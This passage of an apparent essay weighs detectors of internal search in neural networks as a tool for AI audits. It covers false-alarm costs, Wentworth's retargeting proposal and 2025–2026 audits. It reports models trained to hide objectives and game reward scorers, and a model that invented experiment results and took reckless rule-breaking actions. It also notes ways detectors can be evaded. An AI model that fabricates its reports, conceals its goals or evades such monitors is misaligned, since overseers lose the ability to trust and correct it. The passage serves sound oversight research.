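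In one test, the layer learned a miniature Sudoku with a 4-by-4 grid from 9,000 solved puzzles. Without being given the rules, it learned most of them within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than an ordinary network. In another test, it removed noise from a signal. A standard method left an average squared error of 16.5. The layer reduced this to 14.4 when it started from that method's settings, but from random settings its error was 53.3, worse than an ordinary network's 29.8.

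An OptNet layer searches for the answer that best meets an explicit objective, so a search detector should flag it. When the layer solves a Sudoku, its output is a filled grid. *Learning to Sequence and Blend Robot Skills via Differentiable Optimization* (2022) uses the same kind of layer, with the same equation, to weigh a robot's skills against each other during a task, so the layer's output affects how the robot moves.

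Amos and Kolter also prove that an OptNet layer can do everything a standard network layer does. A standard layer computes max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Minimizing ½z² − xz over z ≥ 0 gives the same result: 5 for x = 5, and 0 for x = −3. So one can describe almost any ordinary network as a stack of solved optimization problems. As with the bottle cap, this description is true but uninformative, so a useful detector has to look for the process of searching.

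### Why a noisy alarm may still be worth having

A false alarm wastes an inspection, but a missed danger could do far more harm. We assume for simplicity that an inspection always reveals whether a network is dangerous. In the invented example, following up all 207 alarms takes 23 inspections for each dangerous network found. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous network would be worse than doing 23 inspections. A team with time for only 207 inspections would find nine of the ten dangerous networks by following the detector's alarms, and about two by choosing networks at random.

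Inspecting the 793 unflagged networks would find one additional dangerous network. If missing it would be worse than doing 793 more inspections, the auditors should inspect every network and use the detector only to decide where to start. The argument from high stakes therefore supports a detector most strongly when inspectors are scarce.

Finding a search may also give auditors something to work with, since a search has an objective that they might read or even replace. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing this in three steps:

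1. Find the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process inside the network.
3. Set the target of the search to that concept.

The proposal assumes that the network has such a concept in a usable form and that its search will work for many different targets. If both assumptions hold, the objective that training produced no longer matters. People would still have to pick the right target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

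A commenter objected that most of a network's skill may lie in coming up with candidate plans. No computer can go through 10^100 plans, so a network might generate ten promising ones and choose among them. If all ten are ways to increase sales, changing the objective can only change which of those ways the network chooses.

Another commenter pointed out that someone could set Stockfish's search to keep as many pawns as possible, but its evaluation function would still estimate the chance of winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The pawn-keeping version would have to learn new shortcuts almost from scratch. Wentworth had answered a similar point by arguing that a general search can make its own shortcuts by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a helpful guide wherever the start and exit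 are.

Wentworth also argued that people already have a search process that can take new targets. For example, an acquaintance's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This makes the proposal more plausible but an audit harder, because reading the target of that person's search in December would reveal the task of shipping books and very little about what the person wants from life. Wentworth's answer is to retarget only the outermost search, which passes problems to the others. The first commenter accepted that a network could have this structure but expected search to play a minor part compared with skills specific to the training tasks.

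An auditor trying to learn a network's objective needs to find the outermost search, if there is one. Detecting that search is present somewhere in the network doesn't locate it. The same commenter pointed out that weaker findings can be useful even if the network does no search at all. Evidence that a model is thinking about how to make pathogens would worry an overseer, whatever algorithm the model is running.

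### What false alarms and silence cost

In the example, auditors inspect 198 harmless networks. A greater danger is that they get used to false alarms and start skipping inspections, which is likely when 22 of every 23 alarms are false. If they follow up a random half of the alarms, they will find four or five of the ten dangerous networks, even though the detector flags nine.

People can also put too much trust in the absence of a flag. Only 1 of the 793 unflagged networks is dangerous, but that figure assumes that the detector catches nine out of ten dangerous networks. If it caught only five out of ten, the absence of a flag would be weak evidence of safety, because 0.6% of the unflagged networks would be dangerous, compared with 1% of all networks.

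A search detector could easily miss systems that steer toward outcomes. A guided missile, for example, may steer by formulas, without any search to detect. A language model can search in the text it writes or hand the search to a separate program, and a detector that examines one pass through the network would miss both. Using the detector could also make the problem worse. If developers retrain every flagged network until it is no longer flagged, they may end up keeping the networks whose search is hardest to detect.

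### Questions to ask after a detection

Finding search inside a network is an unreliable warning sign, but auditors can make it much more useful by asking what kind of search they have found. The last column of this table lists the answers for the transformers that fit a regression.

| Question | How to test it | Regression network |
|---|---|---|
| What states does the search range over? | Read the candidates from the network's activity, alter one, and check that the output changes to match | Rules for continuing a sequence |
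| Does it represent the effects of its own output? | Change what will follow from one particular output, supply that information, and check whether the network's choice changes | No |
| How accurate is its model? | Compare the predicted result of each candidate with the real or simulated result | Good on familiar sequences, worse on questions with answers |
| How strong is it? | Vary the time or number of steps, and measure success on a specific harmful task | A few steps, limited by the number of layers |
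| Does its result decide the action? | Replace the winning candidate with another and check which one the system acts on | Yes, the result is the output |
| Does the outcome survive disturbance? | Block the usual route to the outcome and check whether the system finds another | It pursues no outcome beyond the prediction |

Most of these tests need access to the network's internals. Replacing the winning candidate is especially informative, and its results in board games differ between networks. The Sokoban network mostly follows its plans, while Leela's network sometimes discards a winning move it has found. But in the regression network, the search fully determines the output and is still harmless, so no single test is enough.

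Combining the rows helps a lot. To continue the invented example, suppose that 8 of the 9 dangerous networks with alarms search over states of the outside world, and so do 20 of the 198 harmless ones. Keeping only these leaves 28 networks, of which 29% are dangerous. The auditors then test whether the search decides the action and whether the outcome survives disturbance. If 7 of the 8 dangerous networks pass both tests and only 2 of the 20 harmless ones do, 78% of the remaining networks are dangerous. However, the audit misses three of the original ten dangerous networks, one because the detector raised no alarm and two because the later checks cleared them.

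Some reassuring answers also stay true longer than others. Those about strength and accuracy can stop being true when the system gets more computing power or better data, so auditors would have to repeat those tests whenever the system changed.

### What auditors looked for in 2025 and 2026

Published audits have mostly examined a model's objectives, knowledge or behavior directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective by studying the model's internal features, behavior and training data, and did not have to establish that the model ran a search.

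In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of exercise into a benchmark. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor then investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools and submitted up to ten guesses.

The auditor succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and did not look inside the target. Tools that inspect a model's internals gave mixed results, though one that answers questions about internal activity raised success from 0% to 88% for one group of models that opposed AI regulation. None of the 13 sets of tools included a detector of internal search.

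In the benchmark, some tools produced the right evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the auditor, which used them too rarely or could not separate the useful results from the noise. Some made harmless behavior look like misalignment and sent the auditor after false leads. A search detector would probably have similar problems, so it might fail to improve an audit even if it recognizes search accurately.

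Developers' own audits have a similar focus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists the behaviors the company looked for. They include lying, cheating on tasks to earn reward, reasoning toward convenient conclusions, and trying to escape the sealed test environment, but internal search is not among them.

Anthropic looked inside the model using a tool that turns its internal activity into short descriptions in English. An AI investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written. In one coding session, the model wrote that its new strategy won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the descriptions indicated that it was making the experiment up. In other cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action after it had apparently already decided to take it. An auditor who treated that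 written reasoning as the search that decided the action would be studying something that came after the choice.

These examples do not show how common such behavior is, because most came from an early version of the model and from conversations that monitoring had already flagged. Anthropic did not consider the examples signs of significant misalignment. Similarly, Anthropic's June 2026 card for the earlier Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user while internally representing those actions as breaking the rules.

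By November, Anthropic was scoring internal findings by their connection to behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the 1-to-10 scale used for Mythos 5.2. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the internal state has no link to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the state affects a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the audit conversations scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic still gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction, an omission that matters for any test that disturbs a system to find out what it will do.

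A scale like this would suit a search detector better than a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could test the detector by adding it as a fourteenth set of tools in a benchmark like AuditBench. Some of the hidden behaviors should require planning toward an outcome, since flattery probably needs no search. If auditors with the detector find no more of the hidden goals than auditors without it, its alarms are not worth following up, even if it recognizes search well.
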